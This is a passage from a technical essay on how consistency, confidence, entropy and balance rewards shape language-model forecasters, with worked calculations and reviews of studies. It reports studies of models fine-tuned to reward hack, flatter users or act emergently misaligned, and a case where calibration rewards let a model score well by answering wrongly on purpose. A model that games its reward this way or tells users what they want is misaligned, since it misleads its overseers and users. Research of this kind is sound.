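*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studies consistency between a model's responses instead of its probabilities. Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways. They then applied seven consistency training methods, such as training a model to give the same response whether or not the prompt contains a misleading cue.

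Across more than 600 runs, the effect of consistency training depended on the type of misbehavior. It reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, in 63% of runs. It reduced emergent misalignment, harmful behavior that spreads beyond the narrow examples a model was trained on, in 72%. But it reduced sycophancy in only 25%. The sycophantic models had learned to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems and were tested on whether they also confirmed wrong ones. One method, which trains a model's internal activations to match across prompts, lowered reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average but raised sycophancy by 19.

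Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training preserves behavior that is stable across prompts and weakens behavior that varies. The sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. By this account, consistency training would tend to correct a forecaster's beliefs that change with the wording of a question, but preserve false beliefs that it repeats in every wording.

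Agreement may not explain all of these effects. As a control, Africa and Mani trained each model on one of its own responses to each prompt, without selecting for agreement. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and left sycophancy almost unchanged. Training on a model's own text seems to account for much of the improvement, while selecting for agreement seems to make sycophancy worse. Africa and Mani measured rates of misbehavior and performance on general benchmarks, but not how confident or varied a model's probabilities were, so their results can't show whether any of the models collapsed in the sense used here.

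### What decides where training ends up

A simplified calculation shows how much the starting beliefs matter. Suppose a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to more than 1, and training lowers both by following the slope of the penalty used in E-A1. A language model computes a probability from an underlying score, the log-odds $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If each answer has its own score, training changes it at a rate proportional to

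$$\frac{dp}{dz}=p(1-p).$$

This is 0.25 at a probability of 50% but only about 0.01 at 99%, so confident answers barely move at first while uncertain ones change quickly. Following the slope until the two probabilities add up to 1 gives these results:

| Statement and negation before | Statement and negation after |
|---|---|
| 60%, 60% | 50%, 50% |
| 90%, 30% | 84%, 16% |
| 97%, 97% | 50%, 50% |
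| 99%, 97% | 97%, 3% |
| 97%, 99% | 3%, 97% |

If a statement and its negation start with equal probabilities, both end at 50%, however confident the original answers were. When both answers are confident, a difference of two percentage points is enough to produce near certainty in whichever started higher, whether or not it is true. The two collapsed states in E-A1 could have arisen this way, since the untrained model often gave nearly equal extreme answers to a statement and its negation. In a real model, though, all the answers depend on the same parameters, so correcting one pair also changes others.

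The experiments also suggest that the result depends on the model's starting state. In Betz and Richardson's earlier study, models that were more coherent at the start moved less from their original beliefs. Africa and Mani found that consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in Llama models that had only been pretrained, but left it almost unchanged in versions already trained to follow instructions. Earlier studies had found that some of the same methods reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute this to the starting models, which usually gave honest answers when the prompt contained no misleading cue, so training spread those answers to prompts that did contain one.

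The weight on the penalty matters when the model also has another objective. In E-A1, the penalty had a weight of 1. In later runs of the same project, with a 7-billion-parameter model and an accuracy term, one of four collapsed at a weight of 0.3 and neither of two collapsed at 0.15. With a pure consistency reward, lowering the weight can't prevent collapse, because multiplying the whole reward by a constant doesn't change which answers earn the most. A developer can only limit how far training moves the model, for example by training briefly or in small steps.

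Finally, chance plays a large part. The four penalized runs in E-A1 had the same settings, but their accuracy on chained questions ranged from about 50% to 97.5%. Based on the calculation above, one possible reason is that when the model is almost equally confident in two conflicting answers, a small random change early in training can decide which one it keeps.

### How far these results reach

Four runs, two of which collapsed, are too few to estimate precisely how often collapse happens. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 93%. E-A1 also used a small model and templated statements about subjects such as capitals and mountains. Its penalty covered only pairs of answers, so the results don't show whether a wider set of checks would make collapse rarer or only change its form.

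None of these studies trained a large model on questions about future events with arbitrage profit as the only reward. Africa and Mani's study used the largest models, with 70 billion parameters, but rewarded similar responses instead of coherent probabilities. E-A1 took its probabilities from the first word of the answer and was trained by gradient descent directly on the penalty. A current forecasting model would usually reason at length before giving a number, and its developer would reward the finished forecast. Reasoning might help the model find the true source of a contradiction, but it would also let the model learn the simple rules that make a base-rate forecaster coherent.

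These studies report no collapse to a fixed base rate. E-A1's two-answer checks could not have prevented such a collapse. To distinguish it from a collapse to 50%, an experiment would need a set of questions with unequal numbers of yes and no answers.

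## What happens when confidence is rewarded?

Some of the collapsed runs in E-A1 settled near 50% on every question. A designer can discourage that answer by adding a confidence term, an extra reward for probabilities close to 0 or 1. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, the first well-known method to use such a term against the 50% solution. The method was meant to find out what a language model knows even when its written answers are wrong.

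### How contrast-consistent search works

The method leaves the language model unchanged and trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. Burns and colleagues take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They run the model on both versions and record the activations. From each "Yes" version they subtract the average over all the "Yes" versions, and they treat the "No" versions likewise, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word. The probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. If $p^+$ is the number for "Yes" and $p^-$ the number for "No", the loss for one question is

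$$(p^++p^--1)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2 .$$

The first term is the negation check. The second, the confidence term, is small only if at least one of the two numbers is close to 0.

| $p^+$, $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without the confidence term, the first four rows would tie. Without the consistency term, the probe could answer 0 to everything.

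Burns and colleagues also interpret the confidence term as a second consistency rule, the law of excluded middle, under which every statement is either true or false. But that law only limits which worlds are possible. A forecaster that gives 50% to rain and 50% to no rain gives 100% to "rain or no rain", so it obeys the law without being sure of either.

The probe averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained on labeled answers. It was also more robust to misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

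The loss stays the same if you swap $p^+$ and $p^-$ on every question, so it can't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways in their evaluation and kept the better result, which requires knowing the answers. They also outlined a way to determine the direction without labels, using conjunctions.

### Why every optimum is dogmatic

The same weakness affects any reward that combines consistency with confidence. Let $\ell(p)$ be the arbitrage profit, and let $h(p_i)$ be any penalty that is zero when $p_i$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between, such as the entropy of the answer or $p_i(1-p_i)$. With positive weights $a$ and $b$, the reward is

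$$R(p)=-a\,\ell(p)-b\sum_i h(p_i).$$

Neither penalty can be negative, so the reward is at most zero, and it is zero only if both penalties are zero. The first penalty is zero only for coherent forecasts, which are weighted averages of worlds, and the second only if every answer is 0 or 1. An average of ones and zeros equals 1 only if every world with positive weight has a 1 for that question, and it equals 0 only if they all have a 0. So those worlds all have the same answers, which means the forecast is a single world. Conversely, every world has a reward of zero.

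Whatever the weights, the optima are exactly the dogmatic forecasters. For $n$ independent questions there are $2^n$ of them, and the true one gets the same reward as the rest. Consistency alone already accepted all of them. Adding the confidence term removes the uniform and base-rate forecasters from the optima, but it also removes the informed forecaster. If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, a forecaster that assigns that probability has a loss of 0.09 in contrast-consistent search, while one that assigns her 0% has a loss of zero.

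A smaller weight on confidence doesn't avoid this. All coherent forecasts get the same consistency reward, so once a forecast is coherent, even a tiny confidence term determines which way training moves. The weights do affect the path training takes. For example, suppose $h$ is $p(1-p)$, $b$ is more than half of $a$, and a model is certain of both a statement and its negation. Lowering either answer slightly then reduces the confidence reward more than it raises the consistency reward, so training can get stuck at the contradiction even though resolving it completely would give a higher total reward.

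Farquhar and colleagues also point out that, under the original loss, a probe that must give every input the same number does best at 0.4. Its loss there is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, compared with 0.25 at 0.5. Slight incoherence lowers the loss because the confidence term rewards low numbers. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version that also rewards closeness to 1, but this only makes 0.4 and 0.6 equally good.

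### The cost for uncertain events

Consider an event with a true chance of 70%. A forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, where lower is better. A forecast of 100% scores 0 if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't, so its expected score is 0.30. A forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.70. Both extreme forecasts do worse than a constant 50%, which always scores 0.25.

| True chance | Stating the true chance | Certain of the likelier outcome | Always 50% |
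|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2475 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Suppose a forecaster states the true chance, and let $m$ be the chance of the less likely outcome. If it instead states certainty in the more likely outcome, its expected Brier score rises from $m(1-m)$ to $m$, an increase of $m^2$. This increase equals the confidence term in contrast-consistent search when the forecaster states the true chance. At 70%, moving to certainty removes a training loss of 0.09 and adds 0.09 to the expected Brier score.

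Burns and colleagues' loss suits questions about settled facts, such as "Are cats mammals?" If a model is 99% confident of the answer, reporting certainty barely worsens its expected score. Most questions worth asking a forecaster are more uncertain, and reporting certainty scores better on average than a constant 50% only if the likelier outcome has more than a 75% chance.

Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score, where lower is better, discourage this false certainty. On a four-choice question like those in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a random guess scores 0.1875 on average when given with 25% confidence and 0.75 when given with 100% confidence. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained forecasters on real outcomes with several such rules. On 965 held-out questions, every trained version had a better Brier score and lower calibration error than the original model.

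Adding a confidence term to an accuracy reward also spoils the incentive to be honest. Suppose a forecaster minimizes its expected Brier score plus $\lambda p(1-p)$, where $\lambda$ is less than 1. For an event with true chance $q$, its best answer is

$$p=\frac{q-\lambda/2}{1-\lambda},$$

or the nearest of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range. With $\lambda=0.2$, it should say 75% when the chance is 70%, and 100% whenever the chance is 90% or more. With $\lambda=0.6$, a 70% chance is already enough for a forecast of 100%.

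Many models are overconfident even when confidence isn't rewarded. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of solving each of 87 open conjectures it had selected. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, while saying 10% every time would have scored about 0.09. The estimates still contained some information, because a conjecture the model solved had a higher estimate than one it failed to solve about 71% of the time. Rounding every estimate above 50% up to 100% would worsen the overconfidence and erase the ranking among those estimates.

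### What confident probes detect

Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem applies the general point to contrast-consistent search. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, a probe has zero loss if it outputs (1, 0) when the property holds and (0, 1) when it doesn't. Their second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Any probe can be changed to give any desired set of answers, with the same symmetric loss, by replacing $p$ with $1-p$ on both versions of each question where its answer differs from the desired one.

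These theorems prove that such probes exist, but a weighted sum of activations may be unable to produce many of them, and training may never reach the others. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the method finds in practice, using the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead detected perfectly which word had been added.

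In a more realistic test, each prompt included the opinion of a character, Alice, on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that a probe might be detecting only whether the same word appears twice, without representing Alice's beliefs. In another test, the prompt gave examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, misclassified texts about companies but classified other texts correctly. Almost half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies, while doing well on other topics. A probe trained on questions about the future could similarly pick up what a well-known commentator expects.

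A probe's confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) trained probes on UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the text, and its decoder, which writes the answer. The encoder probe's outputs looked much more confident, but it was right only 52.3% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe. They also found that a probe could perform well with most of its outputs close to 0.5, and they recommend that researchers stop interpreting the outputs as probabilities.

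Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed the confidence and consistency terms in turn on five datasets where contrast-consistent search works well. Average accuracy was 95.6% with both terms, 93.8% with confidence alone and 65.4% with consistency alone. Blocking the 50% solution in other ways, such as fixing the length of the probe's weight vector, did not restore the lost accuracy, so the confidence term must do more than exclude that solution.

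According to Schouten and Bloem, the confidence term pulls the probe toward directions in which the activations vary most, since these give the most extreme outputs. In well-constructed pairs, the two versions often differ most in whether the answer is true, so the probe finds that difference. If something else varies more, the confidence term pulls the probe toward that instead. This fits the "Banana" and "Shed" results.

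Later work found the same problem in more natural data. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested contrast-consistent search, other methods that use no labels, and methods that learn from labels on an easier task. On political statements, nearly all the methods predicted a statement's political leaning better than its accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. On solutions to math problems, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions. Changing a solution's punctuation or tense usually had a much smaller effect.

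Canavan and colleagues also mixed math solutions with political value judgments, which have no factual answer. An ideal method would give the math solutions extreme scores and the value judgments intermediate ones, so almost all the variance in the scores would come from the math. In every method tested without labels for the task, the math contributed less than 60% of the variance. Equal confidence on both would give 50%. Methods without a confidence term failed too, so that term can't be the only cause. But a forecaster needs to distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't, and contrast-consistent search did not do that here.

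In a post about their own work, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues said they were more than 95% confident that contrast-consistent search will not directly help implement alignment strategies. They were 70% confident that the same is true of consistency-based methods without labels in general.

### The case for rounding

The best defense of a confidence term relies on the model's starting beliefs to identify the true world, since the reward can't. For a coherent pair, the loss in contrast-consistent search is $(1-p^+)^2$ when $p^+$ is above 50% and $(p^+)^2$ when it is below. Gradient descent on this loss moves a belief of 60% up to 100% and a belief of 40% down to 0%. The term therefore rounds each belief to the nearer extreme, so a belief that starts on the right side of 50% stays there. If pretraining has put the model on the right side for 80% of the questions, 80% of the rounded answers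 will be right.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, by Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), offers evidence for this defense. They trained language models with a single reward, the negative entropy of the model's predictions for each next word, averaged over its response. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 11.0% to 27.0% on the harder AIME problems. Rewarding correct formatting alone gave 77.4% and 15.6%. The models trained on most of the test questions, but without the answers. Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that overconfidence could make the method "fail catastrophically", but they generally found that confidence and accuracy rose together.

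Math problems have settled answers, and Prabhudesai and colleagues measured accuracy rather than Brier scores. Their reward also differs from the confidence terms considered here, which directly penalize a forecast such as 70%. Under their reward, a model that writes "70%" and is sure of each word has low entropy, so it earns a high reward without moving its forecast toward 100%.

Rewarding agreement among repeated answers can have the same effect as a confidence term. If a model answers "yes" with probability $p$, two independent answers agree with probability $1-2p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is 0 or 1. Majority voting, a common version of this idea, samples many answers to a question and rewards those that match the most frequent one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the probability of the initial majority answer then converges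 to 1, provided that it remains the majority answer and each update makes it more likely. If each update doubles the odds of that answer, a 60% majority grows to 75%, then 86%, then 92%, whether or not the answer is correct.

He and colleagues also trained a small model on 25 math problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. In the other three, the preference changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. So the reward mostly did what its defenders say it does, and it seldom corrected an error.

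### When rounding works

Rounding helps only on questions where the model already favors the right answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, for questions with two possible answers, the majority answer is right if each sampled answer has more than a 50% chance of being right, and wrong if it has less. This holds more reliably with more votes. With 25 votes, the majority is right about 85% of the time if each answer has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 15% of the time if each has a 40% chance. A model can be right on most questions overall and still favor wrong answers across a whole topic, where rounding would make it fully confident in those answers.

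Training also has to stay close to simple rounding. In He and colleagues' larger experiments, a model trained by majority vote at first matched one trained on correct answers, but later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the accuracy of majority-vote labels fell steadily before the collapse, which would not have happened if each question had kept its original majority answer. Errors reinforced on some questions can spread to others through the model's shared parameters. Removing the wrong labels stabilized training, which suggests that they caused the collapse, but developers can't remove them without knowing the answers. He and colleagues found that training on small sets of problems avoided collapse even when the model's initial answers were all wrong.

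For forecasts, the questions must also be nearly settled, or the user must need only a yes or no. In the earlier example of 100 candidates, the informed forecaster gave the favorites 60% and the outsiders 10%. Rounding these to 100% and 0% still gives the right result for 78 candidates, but the Brier score worsens from 0.15 to 0.22, slightly worse than the base-rate forecaster's 0.21. After rounding, the user can no longer tell a 60% chance from a 95% chance, which matters when deciding, for instance, how much insurance to buy.

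Logical links between questions make the problem worse, because small doubts accumulate. Suppose ten independent projects each have a 90% chance of finishing on time. A forecaster that rounds each answer up to 100% will be right about nine of them on average. To be consistent, it must also be certain that all ten will finish on time, but the chance of that is only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Rounding that last answer down to 0% would contradict the other ten. An informed forecaster avoids the conflict by answering 90% for each project and 35% for all ten, but the confidence term penalizes all eleven answers.

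If every answer in a set starts below 50%, rounding also changes them all to 0%. A base-rate forecaster that starts at 30% therefore ends at 0%, and each of its answers then receives the full reward for confidence.

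## What happens when uncertainty or variety is rewarded?

A confidence term rewards certainty whether or not the evidence justifies it, and can push every answer to the same side. A designer might respond by rewarding uncertainty, or by rewarding answers that vary from question to question. Researchers call both remedies "entropy regularization", and they use the same name for the confidence term.

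Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, point out that the term "entropy regularization" covers opposite methods. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004) used a confidence term, which lowers the entropy of a classifier's predictions on unlabeled data. Pereyra and colleagues (2017) penalized predictions with too little entropy, which amounts to an entropy bonus. Reinforcement learning researchers use the same kind of bonus to keep a model trying different actions. A balance term also rewards entropy, but it uses the entropy of the average answer across all questions.

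The 100 candidates from the earlier example show how these differ. Forty were favorites with a 60% chance of winning, and sixty were outsiders with a 10% chance. The table gives entropy in bits, so a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1.

| Forecaster | Average entropy of the answers | Entropy of the average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Informed (60% and 10%) | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Base-rate (always 30%) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
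| Uniform (always 50%) | 1 | 1 |
| Certain that a random half will win | 0 | 1 |
| Certain that nobody will win | 0 | 0 |

A confidence term rewards low numbers in the first column, an entropy bonus rewards high numbers in that column, and a balance term rewards high numbers in the second. The informed forecaster has neither the highest nor the lowest number in either column, so none of the three terms favors it.

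### The single optimum of an entropy bonus

Let $\ell(p)$ be the arbitrage profit, $H(p_i)$ the entropy of answer $i$, and $a$ and $b$ positive weights. Adding an entropy bonus to a consistency reward gives

$$R(p)=-a\,\ell(p)+b\sum_i H(p_i).$$

The reward with an entropy term has only one optimum, whereas every dogmatic forecaster tied for the highest reward with a confidence term. Suppose two different forecasts tied for the highest reward. The forecast halfway between them would have an arbitrage profit no higher than the average of theirs and an entropy above the average of theirs. It would therefore receive a higher reward than either, so neither could have been optimal.

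On logically independent questions, the optimum is 50% for every question. On linked questions, it is the most uncertain coherent forecast, provided that consistency has enough weight. For example, the probabilities of "P" and "Q but not P" must add up to the probability of "P or Q". Rewarding entropy alone would make 50% optimal for all three, which is incoherent. If the consistency weight $a$ equals the entropy weight $b$ and the entropy uses natural logarithms, the optimal forecasts are 42%, 42% and 58%, and an opponent can still guarantee a profit of 0.08. The optimum becomes coherent once $a$ is about 2.1 times $b$.

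As with a confidence term, making the bonus very small slows an informed forecaster's drift toward the optimum but doesn't prevent it. If the questions are independent and each answer has its own underlying score, the bonus moves the answers toward 50% without changing their order. If training stopped early, the model would be too cautious but could still tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

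An accuracy reward would stop this drift before it reached 50%. Suppose a forecaster minimizes its expected Brier score minus a bonus of $\lambda p(1-p)$. For an event with true chance $q$, its best answer is

$$p=\frac{q+\lambda/2}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.2$, the forecaster should report 83% when the chance is 90%, and 17% when the chance is 10%. A user who knows $\lambda$ can recover the original chance from these forecasts, but not from forecasts rounded to 0% or 100%.

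An entropy bonus is useful when the rest of the objective pulls strongly toward definite answers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a model without labels to locate the first wrong step in a solution. With a bonus of strength 1, the entropy of the model's predictions fell almost to zero by training step 400. With a strength of 3, it fell gradually, and the model could still consider several candidates for the wrong step. A consistency reward does not pull toward definite answers once the answers are coherent, so nothing balances the bonus.

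### How many possibilities are there?

The most uncertain forecast also depends on how the designer divides the possibilities. As before, let P be a recession next year and Q be unemployment above 6%. There are four combinations of P and Q, but the questions "P", "Q but not P" and "P or Q" don't distinguish a recession with high unemployment from one without it. A designer could therefore list only three worlds instead.

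| Equal weight on | P | Q but not P | P or Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four worlds | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Three worlds | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

A bonus on the entropy of the distribution over worlds produces the answers in the first or second row, depending on the list. If the designer instead rewards the entropy of each answer, the result depends on which questions the designer asks. For the three questions above, the highest-scoring coherent answers are in the second row. If the designer adds a question about Q on its own, the highest-scoring forecast gives Q a probability of 1/2 but leaves P at 1/3, although the forecaster has no evidence that distinguishes P from Q.

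When "P but not Q" is also included, the best forecast gives about 37% each to P and "P but not Q", which leaves no probability for P and Q happening together. Rewarding uncertainty about each answer therefore makes the forecaster certain that a recession and high unemployment won't coincide.

The principle of indifference has the same problem, as the example of the square showed. The physicist E. T. Jaynes extended it into the maximum-entropy rule, under which a person chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what she knows. If she knows only the list of worlds, she assigns them equal probabilities.

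The rule is more useful when she has other evidence. Suppose good evidence puts the chance of a recession at 10%. With four worlds, the rule gives 5% to each of the two worlds with a recession and 45% to each of the others. With three, it gives 10%, 45% and 45%. Either way, "Q but not P" gets 45% and "P or Q" gets 55%, so this evidence removes the disagreement in the table. A consistency reward provides no such evidence.

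Jaynes answered the objection about dividing up possibilities by arguing that two problems with the same stated information should get the same probabilities, so the symmetries of a problem should determine the answer. His best-known example was Joseph Bertrand's 1889 puzzle about the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. Choosing two random endpoints gives 1/3, choosing a random distance from the center gives 1/2, and choosing a random midpoint gives 1/4. Jaynes argued that because the problem doesn't specify the circle's size or position, the answer shouldn't depend on either, and only 1/2 meets that condition.

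This reply helps when a problem has enough symmetry. Unlike two positions on a circle, a recession and high unemployment without a recession are not interchangeable, so symmetry doesn't determine whether to use three worlds or four.

### Interval forecasts

A forecaster could give an interval instead of a single number. It will buy a ticket on the event at the lower price and sell one at the upper price. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* restates Peter Walley's result that an opponent has no Dutch book against a set of intervals if and only if at least one coherent forecast fits inside all of them.

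Suppose the forecaster gives each candidate in a two-candidate race a 55% to 65% chance of winning. A ticket on a candidate pays $1 if that candidate wins. An opponent can sell the forecaster one ticket on each candidate for a total of $1.10 and will have to pay out only $1. If both intervals are 40% to 60%, the opponent can sell the two tickets for only 80 cents or buy them for $1.20, and neither trade guarantees a profit. A forecast of 50% for each candidate fits inside these intervals.

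With intervals, a forecaster can give exactly 50% for a fair coin and 0% to 100% for a question it knows nothing about, whereas a forecast of 50% for both would not distinguish them. The 0% to 100% interval also avoids the problem of counting worlds, because "P", "Q but not P" and "P or Q" can all get it whether the designer lists three worlds or four.

A forecaster that can answer with intervals can also get the best consistency score without knowing anything, by giving 0% to 100% every time. Every coherent forecast fits inside those intervals, so no opponent can exploit them. Widening an interval also never creates a Dutch book. The forecaster that gave both candidates 60% could fix its incoherence by giving both 50% to 60%, without learning anything about the race.

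*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* therefore proposes rewarding narrow intervals with an accuracy score and using bets on questions with known answers to penalize intervals narrower than the evidence justifies. The paper conjectures that the width would settle at the uncertainty that remains given the known answers and their logical relations to the question, but none of its experiments tested this.

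In the paper's simplest case, a series of interchangeable events, the width is expected to match that of a Bayesian credible interval. If 2 of 10 such events have happened, and every frequency was equally likely beforehand, a 95% credible interval for the frequency runs from about 6% to 52%. If 20 of 100 have happened, it runs from about 13% to 29%. A base-rate forecaster would then have sensible error bars, but would still give every event of the kind the same interval.

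The proposal depends on the known answers. Without them, a penalty on width would shrink every interval to a single number, and all the coherent forecasters from before would tie again.

### What happens when training penalizes overconfidence

When the correct answers are known, a designer can penalize overconfidence directly, but a badly chosen penalty can do more harm than the overconfidence did. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained models to answer a question and state their confidence in it. When they rewarded only a good Brier score, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell almost to zero on all four datasets. A model can earn a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in that answer.

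Adding a reward for correct answers fixes this only if the calibration penalty isn't too heavy. Suppose a model's best answer has a chance $p$ of being right and it reports its confidence honestly. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a Brier penalty of weight $k$, it earns on average

$$p-k\,p(1-p).$$

A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero. At $k=1$, an honest attempt earns $p^2$, so it is always worth making. At $k=2$, it earns less than zero whenever $p$ is below 50%, so the model scores higher on hard questions by answering wrongly on purpose.

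Tan and colleagues found this pattern on HotpotQA-Modified, a set of reading questions from which they had removed some of the source texts.

| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

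The heavier Brier penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On a set of difficult math problems, the heavier Brier penalty and the logarithmic penalty each reduced accuracy to almost zero.

Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more than an equal degree of underconfidence, without encouraging deliberate errors. These rewards generally shifted models toward underconfidence, as intended. On the easiest group of the difficult math problems, the model trained with the most cautious reward was 33% accurate, compared with 53% for a model rewarded only for correctness.

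A forecaster that must give a probability for a fixed event can't make itself wrong on purpose in this way, because it doesn't choose the event. The problem returns if the forecaster chooses what to predict, for example by predicting the winner of an election and then stating its confidence. All of these rewards also require known answers.

In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) tried to limit overconfidence without using known answers. Their method samples 16 answers to a math problem and, unlike majority voting, gives every answer some weight, with more for the frequent ones. After training, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.0% on six benchmarks, compared with 42.2% for majority voting and 51.4% for training on correct answers. When they weighted all distinct answers equally, training collapsed sooner than when they rewarded only the majority answer. Rare answers were usually wrong, so giving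 them equal weight taught the model errors.

The abstract describes another part of the method as a penalty on overconfident responses, but the formula penalizes low agreement. In the best setting, it penalizes all 16 answers if fewer than three match. Removing the penalty lowered the average score to 42.1%, and doubling it or requiring five matches instead of three also reduced accuracy sharply. At least eight of 16 answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so at the best setting this penalty would never apply to such a forecast.

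### Rewarding an even split

A balance term leaves each answer free to be confident but penalizes a set of answers that all fall on one side. It comes from clustering, the task of sorting unlabeled data such as photographs into groups. In 2010, Gomes, Krause and Perona, in *Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization*, explained why a confidence term isn't enough for this task: a classifier can be confident about every item by putting them all in one group. They therefore used an objective that John Bridle and colleagues had proposed earlier. For $n$ yes-or-no answers with average $\bar p$, it is

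$$H(\bar p)-\frac1n\sum_i H(p_i).$$

The first part is the balance term, and the second is a confidence term. Together they measure how much information the answers give about which item the classifier received. Gomes and colleagues added a penalty on complicated classifiers because the objective otherwise tends to split the data into too many groups.

For the five forecasters in the first table, this objective equals the second column minus the first. The base-rate forecaster, the uniform forecaster and the one certain that nobody will win all score 0, so the objective excludes the most obvious empty answers. The informed forecaster scores 0.21. The forecaster that is certain about a random half of the candidates scores the maximum of 1, although its answers contain no information about who will win.

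The preference for an even split is also a problem. *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering* (2022) warns that objectives of this kind can produce groups of equal size regardless of how similar the items are. That may be acceptable when sorting photographs, but the share of questions that resolve yes depends on real events, and rewarding an even split can push forecasts away from it.

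Suppose 20 of 100 logically independent questions will resolve yes. A confident forecaster that must split its answers evenly predicts yes for 50 of them. Even if those 50 include all 20 correct ones, the other 30 are wrong, so its Brier score is at best 0.30. A forecaster that predicts 20% every time scores 0.16, and one that predicts no every time scores 0.20. A perfect forecaster would have a Brier score of 0, but it predicts yes for only 20 questions, so the clustering objective gives it 0.72 instead of the maximum of 1. The balance term therefore prevents the true set of answers from being optimal. About 8% of all possible sets of yes/no answers split evenly, and the objective scores all of them higher than the true set.

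Gomes and colleagues allow the designer to replace the even split with any expected proportion. If the designer correctly expects 20% of 100 questions to resolve yes, the perfect forecaster becomes an optimum again, but so does every other forecaster that answers with certainty and says yes exactly 20 times. A forecaster that picks its 20 at random will on average get four of them right, get the other 16 wrong, and miss 16 events that do happen. Its expected Brier score is therefore 0.32, twice that of the base-rate forecaster. The designer also needs a source for the correct proportion, such as similar questions that have already resolved.

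The balance term has no effect if the set pairs every question with its negation, as the negation check does. A coherent forecaster's answers to each pair add up to 1, so the average over the whole set is one half whatever the forecaster believes. A designer could apply the term to only one question from each pair, but then the result would depend on how the questions are worded. "Will the company survive the year?" and "Will the company fail this year?" are about the same event, but the answers are usually mostly yes for a set of questions worded the first way and mostly no for a set worded the second way.

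Choosing between the two wordings at random makes an even split of yes and no answers roughly correct, but it also makes the balance term less useful. A forecaster that predicts every company will survive would answer yes about half the time, so the term would no longer penalize it. The term would still penalize a forecaster that answers yes regardless of the wording, but the negation check already does that.

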